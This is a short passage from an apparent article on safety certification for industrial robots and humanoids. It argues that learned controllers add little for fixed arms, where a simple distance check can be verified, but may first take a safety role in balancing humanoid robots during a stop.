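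Humanoids complicate this estimate. Some may work without barriers in 2027 or 2028, as manufacturers expect, but probably only at selected sites and with people kept far enough away to allow for a fall. Certifying the complete stop will likely take longer because the dedicated standard is still being prepared.

The main assumption here is that fixed arms offer little reason to give a learned controller the safety role. Once a network has located the worker, comparing the distance with a limit takes a few lines of code that anyone can check, so letting the network decide adds risk and gains almost nothing. A legged robot, however, must also keep its balance while it stops. If learned software does the balancing, that software is carrying out the safety function, whether or not a fixed rule triggered the stop. The first certified network in a safety role may therefore be one that balances a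 humanoid robot.
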